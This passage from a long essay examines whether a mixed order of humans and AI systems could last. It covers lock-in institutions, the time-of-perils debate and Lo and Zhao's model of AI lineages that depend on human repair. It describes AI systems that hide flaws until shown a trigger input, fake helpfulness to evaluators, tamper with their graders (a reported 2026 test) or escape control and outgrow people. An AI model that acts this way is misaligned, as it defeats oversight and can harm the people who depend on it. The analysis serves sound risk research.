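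A mixed order of people and AI systems may be safer because the two reason differently and may not share flaws. But this only helps if people can follow the AI systems' arguments well enough to find mistakes in them.

### Systems that keep learning

Critics of this argument object that error correction only preserves stored files, while an institution depends on how its AI systems behave. A system that acts in a changing world has to learn, and learning changes it. Comparing stored copies will not detect a harmful change that arises when an intact program processes new experiences as its designers intended.

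Finnveden and colleagues accept this point. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and the values of AI systems may be too. If so, they couldn't be preserved just by protecting a separate file that learning never touched. The meaning of a goal can also change when the concepts in it change. A system told to protect democracy might come to understand the word differently after a thousand years of new kinds of government.

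Shulman replies that critics overstate the role of error-correcting codes in the argument. The codes keep the original program available for eons, so it can evaluate later changes. He agrees that they do not cover every change that could come from learning, but thinks those changes may leave a system's important properties intact for other reasons.

Keeping an unchanged program is a good reply to the worry that everyone will forget the original goals. Human institutions have no equivalent, because each generation of judges learned the law from the one before. But the program still has to detect harmful changes. Suppose one arises each century and the checks miss one in 1,000. The institution then lasts 100,000 years on average. To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, it could miss only about one in 95,000.

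Tests can miss changes that a system has reason to hide. Finnveden and colleagues expect that testers at least as capable as the system would notice most flaws in their own tests. But some inputs are easy to recognise and almost impossible to produce, such as the prime factors of a sufficiently large number. A system could behave well until somebody showed it those factors, which its testers could not have found. Supervisors could watch the system closely whenever it met an input of this kind, or try to read its intentions from its internal computations. Whether future AI systems will be easy enough to read is uncertain.

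The institution could also stop learning almost entirely by halting technological and social change. A society that never faces new situations has little need to reinterpret its goals. But the Sun will probably make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life in one to two billion years, so a society that stopped changing before it could travel to other stars would die out there.

Another objection is that rigid systems may lose to rivals that change themselves more freely. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the institution already has overwhelming power and can forbid such rivals. In a mixed order, neither side could impose that ban alone.

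### How long such an institution could last

Finnveden and colleagues think their arguments about storing values and resisting outside attack are solid. They are less sure that AI systems would carry out the stored values faithfully. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they can't rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because it would be compatible with complete stagnation. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it is more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they suggest that even sceptics should put the probability at 20% or more.

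Those are probabilities that stability is possible, and the chance that a particular institution would achieve it is lower. People would first have to learn how to give AI systems the intended goals. If they build powerful AI systems without learning this, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned systems to end up ruling the world.

The disruptions they can't exclude are mostly remote. Aliens might be stronger than any civilisation from Earth, but the best models they know of suggest that first contact is probably billions of years away. Usable energy will eventually run out, and some unknown physical event might affect the whole universe. Their main uncertainty about deliberate attacks concerns a less remote risk. A world that depends on one centralised system might be open to a cyberattack that would do much less damage in a more divided world.

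None of this is direct evidence that the hazard would be as low as 1 in 10 million a year, the level that gives a 90% chance of lasting a million years. Nobody has observed an institution for long enough to measure such a rate. The argument is that little danger would remain once the known causes of failure were removed. This is reasonable for causes such as old age, but weaker for a kind of institution that might fail in ways no state has.

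The institution would not have to be this reliable from the start. Forethought describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that is secure for 10 years uses the time to make itself secure for the next 20, then for the 40 after that, and so on. Whether this leads to permanent survival depends on the risk in each stage. If every stage has a 5% chance of failure, the government has a 42% chance of getting through the 17 stages that take it past a million years, but it is certain to fail eventually. If the risk starts at 5% and halves with each stage, it has about a 90% chance of never failing. To have a chance of surviving permanently, a government therefore has to make each stage safer than the last as well as longer.

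### Whether two power-holders could do the same

Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution with a single set of goals and no serious rival, so their argument does not apply directly to a mixed order. Elsewhere in the *AGI and Lock-In* discussion, Finnveden agreed that competition between several powers could prevent lock-in. But he also thought there was a real chance that the powers would agree on a stable compromise, or that each would become stable on its own because defence was much easier than attack. He admitted he believed this largely because it sounded plausible and he had heard no strong argument for an alternative.

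The compromise could be a treaty that AI systems enforce. In Forethought's example, two countries build all their military and police AI systems to uphold the same treaty. Each country would have to verify that the other's systems really had this goal, which would require much better methods for examining the inner workings of AI systems. If they succeeded, neither could break the treaty later, because its own military and police systems would refuse to help.

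If humans and AI systems signed such a treaty, humans would have to give up command of their armies. The enforcers would stop either side from removing the other, but they could remove either side themselves. The treaty would be a single set of goals backed by overwhelming force, so the lock-in argument would apply to it. But human power would depend entirely on the enforcers' loyalty to the treaty's text. Heitzig and Potham's two-button model has the same weakness, since only the AI system's objective protects the human.

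If defence were easy enough, humans and AIs could each keep their own weapons, and no enforcer would be needed. Humans would keep independent power, but the methods that make an AI institution stable would work only on the AI side. AI systems can be copied, inspected and reset, whereas people die, change their minds and raise children who disagree with them. Formation Research, which studies lock-in, similarly notes that a group of humans and digital minds would still be subject to human error.

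Humans and AI systems would also face different natural dangers. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate of about 1 in 10,000 for the existential risk from natural disasters this century. If that risk never changed, humans would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years. The AI systems might survive nearly all of these disasters, since they would not catch diseases or need crops. A disaster that killed all humans would end the order even if the AI systems survived. Better technology could protect people too, if somebody provided it.

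A government that no longer needs human soldiers and workers is hard to overthrow, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that needing them is one of the main reasons governments serve people at all. Finnveden and colleagues address part of this worry by pointing out that an institution could prevent revolutions and still let people change it by voting. The vote would count only as long as the AI systems kept carrying out the result.

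### A mixed order that nobody can leave

If humans and AI systems made their arrangement stable enough to last forever, the arrangement would itself be an absorbing state, so absorption would no longer mean that power-sharing had failed. Finnveden and colleagues observe that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering some stable state will eventually enter one, so the important question is which one it enters first. Suppose that in each century a mixed order has a 0.2% chance of ending in the permanent loss of human power and a 0.3% chance of becoming permanent. Its chance of eventually becoming permanent is then 60%. If the chance per century of becoming permanent doubles to 0.6%, the eventual chance rises to 75%.

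But the terms would become permanent too. A treaty might give humans half of all political power for ever, or only a token share. It might guarantee basic rights to everyone, or treat AI systems as property even if they turned out to be capable of suffering. People who later saw a mistake in the terms might be unable to correct it. Finnveden and colleagues therefore think some kinds of lock-in would be existential catastrophes, but also that some stability may be necessary to stop bad values from being locked in later.

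Whether to wait for better terms depends on how likely humans are to lose power permanently in the meantime. At 0.2% per century, a thousand years of further negotiation adds a risk of about 2%. At 1% a year, waiting 50 years adds a risk of about 40%, so people might sensibly accept terms they dislike.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest a compromise in which an institution resists every kind of change except a few that it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. To keep a way out of bad lock-ins, Formation Research proposes designing AI systems that restart regularly or stop working after a set time. Both ideas would let people correct mistakes, but any opportunity to improve the order could also be used to destroy it. If each generation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of voting away human power for good, the order would last 1,000 generations on average and would be certain to end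 eventually. The founders could forbid that vote and leave everything else open to change, but they would then have to decide for all later generations exactly what counted as human power.

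## The view that there is no good reason to expect the danger to fade

Any case for lasting safety needs a reason to believe that the risk will fall and stay low, and the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that anyone has given a good one. His 2022 paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, called the time-of-perils hypothesis "probably false". The published version, *High risk, low reward* (2023), makes the weaker claim that the hypothesis is not well supported. This is easier to defend, because a lack of good arguments that the risk will fall is not evidence that it will stay high.

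Thorstad mainly challenges the belief that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable. Many people who hold this belief also think the risk is very high, and he takes 20% per century as a typical figure. He uses a simple model to show that the two beliefs are hard to reconcile unless the risk will soon drop.

### What a constant risk implies

The model comes from Ord. Each century that humanity survives is worth a fixed amount v, extinction ends all value, and the risk r is the same in every century. The expected value of the future is then

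V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

The whole future is worth only four centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 centuries if it is 0.1%. These figures are one less than the average wait of 1/r centuries because they count only the centuries that humanity completes.

Suppose someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f but can't affect later risks. The chance of getting through the century rises by f × r. If humanity does get through, it has gained one century and faces the same prospects as before, which together are worth v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r. The gain is therefore f × r × v/r = f × v. The level of risk cancels out because a higher risk makes a catastrophe this century more likely but also shortens the future humanity can expect if it survives. Halving the risk is worth half a century whether it starts at 20% or 2%.

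Lasting reductions help more, but not as much as one might expect. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in every century adds only about 56 years to humanity's expected future. Cutting it by 90% in every century adds 45 centuries, but a constant 2% risk per century still makes eventual extinction certain.

### A short peril and a low risk afterwards

Thorstad thinks the best way to defend both beliefs is to assume a time of perils. In his version, the risk is r for N centuries and then drops to a lower level s. The expected value of the future becomes

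V = v × (1 − (1 − r)^N) × (1 − r)/r + v × (1 − r)^N × (1 − s)/s.

The first part is the value of the perilous centuries, and the second is the value of the safer future multiplied by the chance of reaching it. The table gives the expected number of centuries if the risk is 20% per century during the perilous period.

| Later risk per century | After 2 perilous centuries | After 10 perilous centuries | After 50 perilous centuries |
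|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65 | 14 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 641 | 111 | 4 |
| 0.01% | 6,401 | 1,077 | 4 |

Humanity can expect a long future only if the perilous period is short and the later risk is very low. At a 20% risk per century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two centuries, an 11% chance of surviving ten, and about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving fifty. *High risk, low reward* compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, it makes sense to try hard to survive it. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time that remains.

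The same two conditions determine the value of reducing the risk now. Thorstad says that cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries if the peril lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.1%. But his formula gives 16 for those values, and would give 160 only if the later risk were 0.01%.

### A drop is different from a continuing decline

Even the safe world in this model eventually ends, because its risk is low but constant. At 0.01% per century, half of such worlds end within about 6,900 centuries. A drop in risk makes the expected future longer, but the world can last forever only if the risk keeps falling.

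Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then drops to 0.1% per century. If it stays there, the chance of lasting forever is zero. If it instead keeps falling by 1% of its current level each century, the chance is about 58%.

Even a slow decline in risk can leave some chance of permanent survival. If the risk starts at 20% per century and falls by a tenth each century, it takes about 50 centuries to reach 0.1%. That is far too slow to count as a short time of perils, but humanity still has a 12% chance of lasting for ever. If the risk stayed at 20%, the chance of surviving just those 50 centuries would be 1 in 70,000. So someone could agree with Thorstad that the danger will not pass quickly and still think that a mixed order might survive.

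Over a finite horizon, a large enough drop in risk could suffice. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) describes Thorstad's later paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, as arguing that the case for reducing existential risk is much weaker once a few errors are corrected. One error, as summarized in the forum post *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David*, is to forget that blocking one danger leaves the others in place. To last a billion years, humanity would probably need to keep total risk very low for a very long time. If the risk were constant, an even chance of lasting that long would require a risk of about 1 in 14 million per century, nearly three million times lower than 20%.

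### Wisdom and better institutions

Pessimists about existential risk usually blame technology, which has given people new ways to destroy themselves. Thorstad points out that the same reasoning suggests the risk will rise, because future technology will be more powerful still. Anyone who expects the risk to fall has to explain why people will learn to manage new dangers faster than they create them.

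Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad objects that neither explains why wisdom should grow quickly or how it would reduce the risk by so much. The risk has to fall 2,000-fold, from 20% per century to 0.01%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that an optimist might expect prejudice to recede and people to get more used to thinking about global risks, but Thorstad considers trends like these too modest to end a time of perils.

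Ord also hopes that humanity as a whole will acquire virtues such as unity and patience, even if individuals change little. Thorstad uses a rough calculation to argue that unity would not be enough. If a country with 5% of the world's people came to care equally about everyone, it would have 20 times as many people to protect. Reducing existential risk would then matter at most 20 times as much to it, which is well short of the improvement pessimists need.

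This calculation measures how much more people would care about the risk, which may be very different from how far the risk would fall. Unity could also remove some dangers directly, such as the weapons that countries build because they fear one another. But in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, although a united world has a lower hazard than a divided one, its hazard falls no faster in the long run.

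Some political systems have tried to make government more patient by appointing commissioners or citizens' assemblies to represent future generations. Thorstad accepts that such reforms can help, but he thinks voters would reject a government much more patient than they are. This is a serious problem if safety depends on large sacrifices for people in the distant future, but it matters less if people would pay for safety to protect their own lives, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume.

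### Economic growth

*High risk, low reward* ranks the economic argument among the best arguments for a time of perils. Thorstad was responding to Aschenbrenner's original model, in which some people produce consumer goods, others produce safety, and risk rises with consumption. He objects that the model describes climate change better than it describes the dangers pessimists fear most. Engineered diseases and misaligned AI become more dangerous as technology improves, even if consumption doesn't rise.

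Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later model largely meets this objection, because in it technology raises the hazard unless people pay to reduce it. But Thorstad also doubts that spending can always reduce the danger, which is a problem for both models. With present technology, no amount of extra labour would stop a large asteroid. People would first have to learn how to deflect one, and the same knowledge could be used to push asteroids towards the Earth. Thorstad notes that leading pessimists, including Ord, therefore think deflection research would be a bad idea.

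A mixed order might face the same problem with AI systems that police other AI systems, since systems strong enough to stop a takeover may also be strong enough to carry one out. The later model assumes that sacrifices for safety can reduce the hazard faster than technology raises it, which is less likely if the tools used for protection are also dangerous.

Like Shulman, Thorstad doubts that governments would spend close to the best amount on safety. He adds that politicians who face frequent elections have little reason to plan for distant centuries.

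### Settling space

Some people expect the danger to pass when humanity spreads to other planets, because a single disaster could then no longer kill everyone. Thorstad agrees that this would protect people from natural disasters, since asteroids are very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts the existential risk over the next century at only 1 in 10,000 from nature and 1 in 1,000 from climate change, compared with about 1 in 6 from all causes. Removing both would reduce the total only from about 16.7% to 16.6%.

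Settlements in the solar system would probably help less against the larger dangers. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a superintelligent machine could take control of the Earth and then fail to deal with a few colonists on Mars. People who deliberately released a deadly disease on Earth could also try to send it to other planets.

Distance would help more against accidents. If a disease escaped from a laboratory, people might notice it before a ship carried it to Mars, and the journey would give the colonists time to prepare. Settlements in space would be copies of civilisation, so like the copies that Sandberg and Armstrong studied, they would do little against a danger that can reach them all.

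Settlements around different stars might be safer, because even light takes years to travel between them. Thorstad accepts this but thinks that settling other stars will take many millennia, which is too late to end a short time of perils. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity has only about a 1% chance of lasting another 2,000 years. At 1% per century, the chance is 82%. His objection is therefore strong against people who think the present risk is very high, but much weaker against those who think it is moderate.

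### Arguments that rely on AI

In both versions of the paper, Thorstad leaves aside the argument that AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single power that could manage every existential risk. He says in a note that this argument raises too many questions to settle in one paper. If his other objections succeed, the case for a falling risk rests mainly on this argument.

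A critical reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, agrees with Thorstad that it is not enough to remove some dangers while others remain, or to suppress them all for a while. But a benign AI system with a permanent advantage over all its rivals might suppress the dangers for good. The reply suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something, whether AI, space settlement or an unforeseen development, will secure humanity's long-term survival. This is a subjective guess, and nobody has a reliable way to check it.

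Even if such an AI system kept everyone safe, nobody could challenge its power, so it would end the mixed order unless its purpose was to enforce a settlement between humans and other AI systems. Anyone who wants both safety and shared power therefore needs a different argument, in which the hazard falls while neither side can remove the other.

### Does a constant risk need less defence?

Thorstad regards the time of perils as a strong assumption that needs good evidence. Some critics reply that most of its surprise comes from the claim that the risk is high now. If the risk was very low for most of history and has since jumped to 20% per century, something extraordinary has already happened, and a return to the old level need not be more surprising than staying at the new one forever.

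Ord estimates the risk from natural disasters at 1 in 10,000 per century, which roughly indicates the risk humanity faced before it invented dangerous technology. This is the same as the lowest later risk in the table above, so the time of perils does not require humanity to become safer than it was then, although lasting a billion years or for ever would.

This reply is weaker if the cause of the higher risk remains. A patient's risk of death returns to normal when an infection clears, but the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons or engineer viruses is likely to last. The risk could also keep returning to the same peak, which would eventually be fatal even if most centuries were safe.

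A constant risk is also a strong assumption. For the risk to stay at 20% for fifty centuries, a civilisation would have to keep inventing new dangers and new protections that almost exactly balanced. Thorstad can reply that he uses the constant risk as a starting point and does not predict it. But then his model shows only what would follow if the risk stayed the same, and gives no reason to think that it will.

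Some risks do not repeat. *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that people are unsure whether certain suspected dangers exist. Suppose a new technology has a 20% chance of killing everyone when it arrives, and poses no danger after that if it doesn't. Humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving the next ten centuries, compared with 11% if it faced a separate 20% risk in each century. In a mixed order, this is reassuring only if later AI systems do not bring the same danger back.

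Uncertainty about the size of a constant risk makes long survival more likely than it would be at the average risk, as in Shulman's example. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the *Stern Review*'s figure of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely to be right, humanity has an 18% chance of lasting 10,000 years, compared with 0.4% at the average of the two rates.

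If the risk is constant and above zero, humanity has no chance of lasting for ever, even if we are unsure how high the risk is. It has a chance only if the risk might keep falling fast enough. If there is a 10% chance that it does, and a 90% chance that it settles at some level above zero, the chance of lasting for ever is at most 10%.

A small chance of safety can still justify a great deal of effort. A 1% chance of lasting a billion years adds 10 million years to the expected future, so some critics think Thorstad needs to show that a safe future is almost impossible, not just unlikely. In a 2025 comment on *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David*, Philip Trammell went further, writing that every important argument Thorstad makes against the astronomical value of reducing existential risk had been refuted before he made it. This is compatible with his and Aschenbrenner's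 view that the time-of-perils hypothesis has lacked a proper defence, because a 1% chance of safety may be enough to make reducing the risk extremely valuable even though it leaves a 99% chance that safety never comes.

### When the risk takes other shapes

Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the constant-risk model so that the risk can follow any path from year to year. In one example, humanity faces a 20% risk over the first century and 0.01% a year after that, in a universe that lasts 10,000 years. Humanity's expected future is then about 5,117 years, and halving the risk for the first five years adds about 29 years. If the universe never ended, the expected future would rise only to about 8,089 years, because a risk of 0.01% a year is still substantial over such long periods.

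He also considers a future with two "great filters", periods of unusually high risk that a civilisation has to get through. AI might be the first, and a later one might be escaping the dying Sun or meeting hostile aliens. Risk would then fall only temporarily after the first filter.

His results let us compare how long humanity can expect to last under each pattern of risk. If each future year is worth the same, the value of a small cut in the first year's risk depends on that risk multiplied by the expected length of the future. With his default settings, the expected future is about 18 times as long with a single time of perils as it would be if the starting risk never changed. With two filters it is about 15 times as long, so a second filter shortens it surprisingly little. With a gradually declining risk, it is only 5% longer than with an unchanging one.

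How much a steady decline helps depends on how fast and how far the risk falls. A risk that started at 20% per century and fell by 1% of its current level each century would produce roughly the same 5% over his horizon of 120,000 years. As before, the chance of lasting for ever would be less than one in a billion, compared with 65% if the risk fell by half each century.

Muñoz Morán proves that if the risk settles at any level above zero, the expected value of the future is finite, even if yearly value grows in any of the ways he considers. The proof does not apply if the risk falls exponentially to zero. Humanity then has some chance of surviving for ever, and even a one-in-a-billion chance makes its expected lifespan infinite.

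The rate of decline also depends on how long protective measures last. Muñoz Morán suggests that few measures will reduce the risk for more than about 50 years, because political and technological changes weaken them. If he is right, the constant effort that Ord hopes will be enough would eventually stop lowering the risk, leaving it above zero. To keep the risk falling, each generation would have to do more than the last or find protections that outlast it.

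## Whether shocks push humans and AI towards coexistence or collapse

A mixed order might become safer without anyone planning it, if every shock it survived left it stronger. Something like this may have happened to human populations. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, used radiocarbon dates to trace the rise and fall of populations in 16 regions over 30,000 years. They found 154 downturns, with a median length of 98 years. Where downturns were more frequent, populations tended to shrink less in each one and recover better afterwards. Farmers and herders had more downturns than most other groups but were more resilient overall.

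Companies may not benefit in the same way. *The mortality of companies* reports one view, supported by data from Italy, Spain and France, that company lifespans roughly follow an exponential distribution. If so, an old company is about as likely to fail next year as a young one, despite having survived many more shocks. Another view is that companies become more fragile with age because they specialise in familiar conditions and then meet a new kind of shock.

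The pattern a mixed order would follow depends on how a shock changes the relationship between people and AI systems. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (November 2026), Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT propose a model in which shocks can make AI systems more helpful to people, because the systems need people to repair them.

### Shared failures and human repairs

The AI systems in the model belong to lineages, such as all the copies of one model family. An AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment and lasts between three months and a year, so a human generation contains 25 to 120 of them. Each AI generation has a probability p of a shock, such as a software fault or a power failure, that hits all the systems at once.

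Each copy either helps people or serves only itself. A self-serving copy spends everything it earns on making more copies. A helpful one spends a fraction c of its earnings on something useful for people, such as running a health service, so helpful copies multiply more slowly in normal times.

After a shock, copies survive only if someone restores them. People restore a helpful copy with probability s and a self-serving one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they direct their help. AI systems may also be able to restore some copies by themselves. In the model, lineages that grow faster become more common whether or not the AI systems plan ahead or care about people.

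Some evidence suggests that AI systems fail together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a few models now support services in health care, finance and education, so a fault in one can spread to everything that depends on it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites findings that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more likely to fail together than two weak models from the same company.

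However, a shared mistake is much milder than the shocks in the model. A system that gives a wrong answer usually keeps running, so no one has to restore it.

### How much help selection favours

Suppose a shock comes in 5% of AI generations, a copy that helps gives up 10% of its earnings, and only copies that help are restored after a shock. A lineage that never helps doubles in every normal generation, but the first shock wipes it out. A lineage that always helps grows 1.8-fold in a normal generation and keeps its size in a shock. A lineage in which half the copies help grows 1.9-fold in a normal generation and loses half its copies in a shock. After 100 generations with five shocks, the half-helpful lineage is about five times as large as the fully helpful one.

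Helping works like insurance, and the best amount depends on how often disaster strikes and how much the insurance costs. Let f be the share of copies that help. In a shock, the lineage's size is multiplied by f × H, where H is the number of copies that people restore for each helpful one. In a normal generation it is multiplied by m(1 − cf), where m is the growth of a self-serving copy. Because these changes multiply over time, the lineage with the highest average logarithm,

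p × log(fH) + (1 − p) × log(m(1 − cf)),

eventually outgrows the rest. This average is highest when p/f = (1 − p)c/(1 − cf), which gives f = p/c.

That is the result when people make no mistakes and AI systems can't restore themselves. In general, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)k/r.

Here r is 2s − 1, the difference between a helpful and a self-serving copy's chances of getting help, and k is the AI systems' own capacity to recover divided by the capacity people provide. If the formula gives a negative number, selection favours no help, and if it gives more than 1, every copy helps.

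Lo and Zhao call the three terms hedge, leakage and substitution. The hedge is the value of helping as insurance. Leakage reduces that value because self-serving copies sometimes get repaired by mistake, so they get the insurance without helping. Substitution reduces it further because a lineage that can repair itself needs people less.

With p at 5% and c at 10%, the hedge is 50%. If people direct their help correctly 90% of the time, leakage lowers this by 12 percentage points. If AI systems have a fifth of people's capacity to restore copies, substitution lowers it by another 24 points. Selection then favours a helpful share of only about 14%.

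Helpfulness is easier to lose when shocks are rarer. If a shock comes in 2% of generations and helping still carries a 10% penalty, the hedge is 20%. Selection then favours no help at all if people's accuracy is below about 86%, even when AI systems depend on them completely. If AI systems have more than about a fifth of people's capacity, selection favours no help however accurate people are.

People could avoid relying on shocks by rewarding helpful systems in normal times as well. If the reward is a fraction B of a copy's normal earnings, selection favours full helpfulness whenever r × B is at least c. With 90% accuracy and a 10% cost of helping, a reward of 12.5% is enough. The reward works even if AI systems can repair themselves, but people would have to keep paying it, and they probably couldn't if the AI economy became a thousand times larger than the human one.

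### How much help people need

Selection favours whatever makes AI lineages grow, which may not be enough for people. In the model, the human population grows at the rate

g + E × (f × b − (1 − f) × d),

where g is its growth rate without AI, b is the benefit from helpful systems and d is the harm from self-serving ones. E measures how strongly AI affects people, and it rises with the number of AI systems per person.

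If AI systems keep becoming more numerous relative to people, E approaches its maximum. Human growth is then zero when the helpful share is

(d − g/E) ÷ (b + d).

For example, suppose help and harm are equally strong, and people's own growth offsets 36% of the harm that an entirely self-serving AI population would do. The required share is then 32%. AI systems that were helpful 14% of the time would still do people some good, but the human population would shrink towards zero if AI could outgrow people without human help.

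### The same start with different luck

So far, people's capacity to repair AI systems has been fixed. In another version of the model, it rises and falls with the human population. More people can restore more systems, which makes helping people more valuable to AI lineages, and the extra help lets the human population grow further. If the population falls, the same feedback shrinks it further.

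Lo and Zhao simulated two orders with the same settings and starting point. Shocks came in 10% of AI generations on average, the cost of helping was 20%, people's accuracy was 98%, and the required helpful share was 32%. Under the formula, selection favours that much help only if people have nearly six times the AI systems' own capacity to recover. Both simulations began below this level.

In one simulation, five shocks struck during the first human generation. They kept AI numbers down while the human population grew, and the helpful share passed 32% in the fourth human generation, after which both populations grew without limit. In the other, only one shock struck in the first generation. AI systems multiplied faster and did enough harm to make the human population shrink before the helpful share reached 32%. People's capacity to help then shrank too, the helpful share fell to zero, and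 the human population declined towards zero while AI kept growing.

The two orders differed only by chance, and the one with more early shocks led to the better outcome. Lo and Zhao chose this pair to show both outcomes, so it does not indicate how likely each is. Their set of 1,000 random shock sequences is a better guide. People won the race within ten human generations in 52% of these sequences, and might have won later in some of the other 48%.

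### Why the danger comes early

Winning the race is permanent in this model. Once the helpful share is above the required level, the human population grows. Its capacity to repair AI systems then can't fall, so the helpful share can't fall either, and the population grows again in the next generation. This repeats in every later generation, whatever shocks occur.

The hazard therefore drops to zero for orders that pass the threshold, and with these settings the chance of eventual survival is at least about 52%. As in the random walk without a ceiling, an order that survives its weak early period can become too strong to fail. Here it gains strength because people and AI systems each benefit from the other's growth.

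This makes the early years especially important. A deliberate slowdown in AI growth during the first few generations could have the same effect as a run of lucky shocks, by giving people time to build their capacity. In the formula, the helpful share does not depend on how fast AI systems multiply in normal times, so a slowdown need not make them less helpful. A slowdown after people had passed the threshold would not improve their chance of survival.

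### When human help is spread too thin

All this assumes that people can repair any number of AI systems as easily as a few. That is reasonable for software, since one patch can repair every copy, but less reasonable for repairs that need replacement chips, electricity or an engineer's time, because what one system uses is not available to another.

Lo and Zhao also consider a version in which all AI systems share a fixed amount of human help. If the number of systems doubles, each gets half as much help, and the ratio k in the formula doubles. The helpful share falls as the number of systems grows, even if the systems are no better at repairing themselves and people are just as careful about which systems they help.

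In this version, humans are certain to be eliminated if two further conditions hold. An entirely self-serving AI population must do enough harm that the human population eventually shrinks, and AI must be able to grow faster without human help than people would grow without AI. Early luck can then only delay elimination. A shock may restore some helpfulness by reducing the number of AI systems, but eventually there are too many systems for a shock to do this again.

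AI systems need little ability to recover from shocks to grow without people. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, a self-serving lineage grows by 50% in a normal generation, and a shock comes once in 20 generations on average. Over the 19 normal generations, the lineage grows about 2,200-fold, so it can keep growing if slightly more than one copy in 2,200 survives each shock. If one human generation lasts as long as 50 AI generations, even a survival rate modestly above that would let the lineage outgrow people.

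The theorem assumes that the total amount of human help is fixed, which may be too pessimistic. If people used their gains from AI to expand their repair capacity as fast as the number of AI systems grew, each system would get as much help as before. But people would have to keep expanding that capacity at the same pace for as long as the number of systems kept growing.

People might also stop choosing carefully which AI systems to help. Checking which systems are really helpful takes effort, but everyone may benefit from it. If the benefits are shared equally, people who don't check have a small advantage, and Lo and Zhao prove that those who do check gradually disappear. This too leads to humans being eliminated if AI can outgrow people unaided.

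This would be slow as a biological process. If being careful reduced people's growth rate by 5 percentage points per generation, careful people would take 44 generations, or more than 1,000 years, to fall from 90% of the population to 50%. But habits can spread much faster than genes. A company that restarted whichever AI system was cheapest could undercut a more careful competitor within months.

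### When AI cannot recover alone

In the model, AI systems can't drive the human population to zero if they can't recover from shocks at all without people. As people become fewer, they can restore fewer systems after each shock. The AI population then shrinks and does less harm, so the human population can recover.

In a simulation of this case, selection favoured a helpful share of only 20%, well below the required 32%. The human population declined as AI grew, but then the AI population collapsed and people recovered. AI grew again once people were numerous. The systems never became helpful enough, but AI's weakness protected people.

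This protection is incomplete. The proof shows that the human population does not shrink towards zero for good, but it sets no minimum size. The model also allows fractions of a person, so a tiny population can always grow back. In a real population, a deep enough decline could leave too few people to have children, and extinction would then be an absorbing state.

Dependence might not last either. AI lineages can put their earnings into learning to repair themselves instead of helping people, and selection favours whichever gives more protection per unit of earnings given up. In one example, people direct their help with 95% accuracy and helping reduces a lineage's earnings by 10%. Each unit of earnings given up by helping then yields nine units of recovery. If self-repair yields more than nine, the helpful share that selection favours would drop from about 45% to zero, and nothing would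 restrain the competition that Hendrycks fears.

AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra describes the end of this dependence in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to run power plants, mines and chip factories, and build the robots that maintained them. In January 2026, she thought AI systems clearly could not do this yet, but more likely than not would be able to within ten years.

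In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots and self-driving cars, disagree about when AI will no longer need humans. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years below 10%, and his median estimate is 50 years. He expects robots to remain expensive and hard to repair for a long time. Cotra thinks that poor software holds robots back more than poor bodies do, and that companies will have strong reasons to automate chip production.

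While AI still needs people, that need protects their power only if they can withhold their help. Lee can imagine a society in which an AI system makes all the important decisions and directs people through cameras and earpieces, although he doubts that people would put up with it. Such a system might need people only as labour. It would have a strong reason to keep them alive, but if they could never regain any influence, the mixed order would still have ended.

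### After human control ends

At present, people can influence AI systems more directly, because they decide which ones to deploy, fund and copy. They can penalise self-serving systems by limiting how many copies anyone may run. Lo and Zhao show that the harshest penalties are not always best.

Suppose being helpful reduces a system's growth by 10%, faking helpfulness reduces it by 15%, and escaping human control reduces it by 20%. Evaluators never catch the fakers, and they misjudge one in ten of the other systems. If the penalty evaluators impose is less than about 12% of a system's growth, self-serving systems do best. If it is more than about 56%, fakers do best, because evaluators sometimes punish honest systems by mistake. Truly helpful systems do best only between these two levels. Lo and Zhao mention a 2026 test at OpenAI as evidence that AI systems try to deceive evaluators. In that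 test, about 1,200 AI agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

Even if control produces truly helpful systems, they may not stay common once it ends. Suppose people then repair helpful and self-serving systems alike, but helping others causes fully helpful systems to leave 5% fewer successors than self-serving ones in each AI generation. After 50 AI generations, or about one human generation, the ratio of fully helpful to self-serving systems falls to about 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%, of its starting value.

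The helpful share of all systems falls more slowly at first. If 99% of systems are helpful when control ends, 88% are helpful after one human generation, 37% after two and 4% after three. A society could therefore give up control, see little change for 25 years, and conclude that it had made the right decision.

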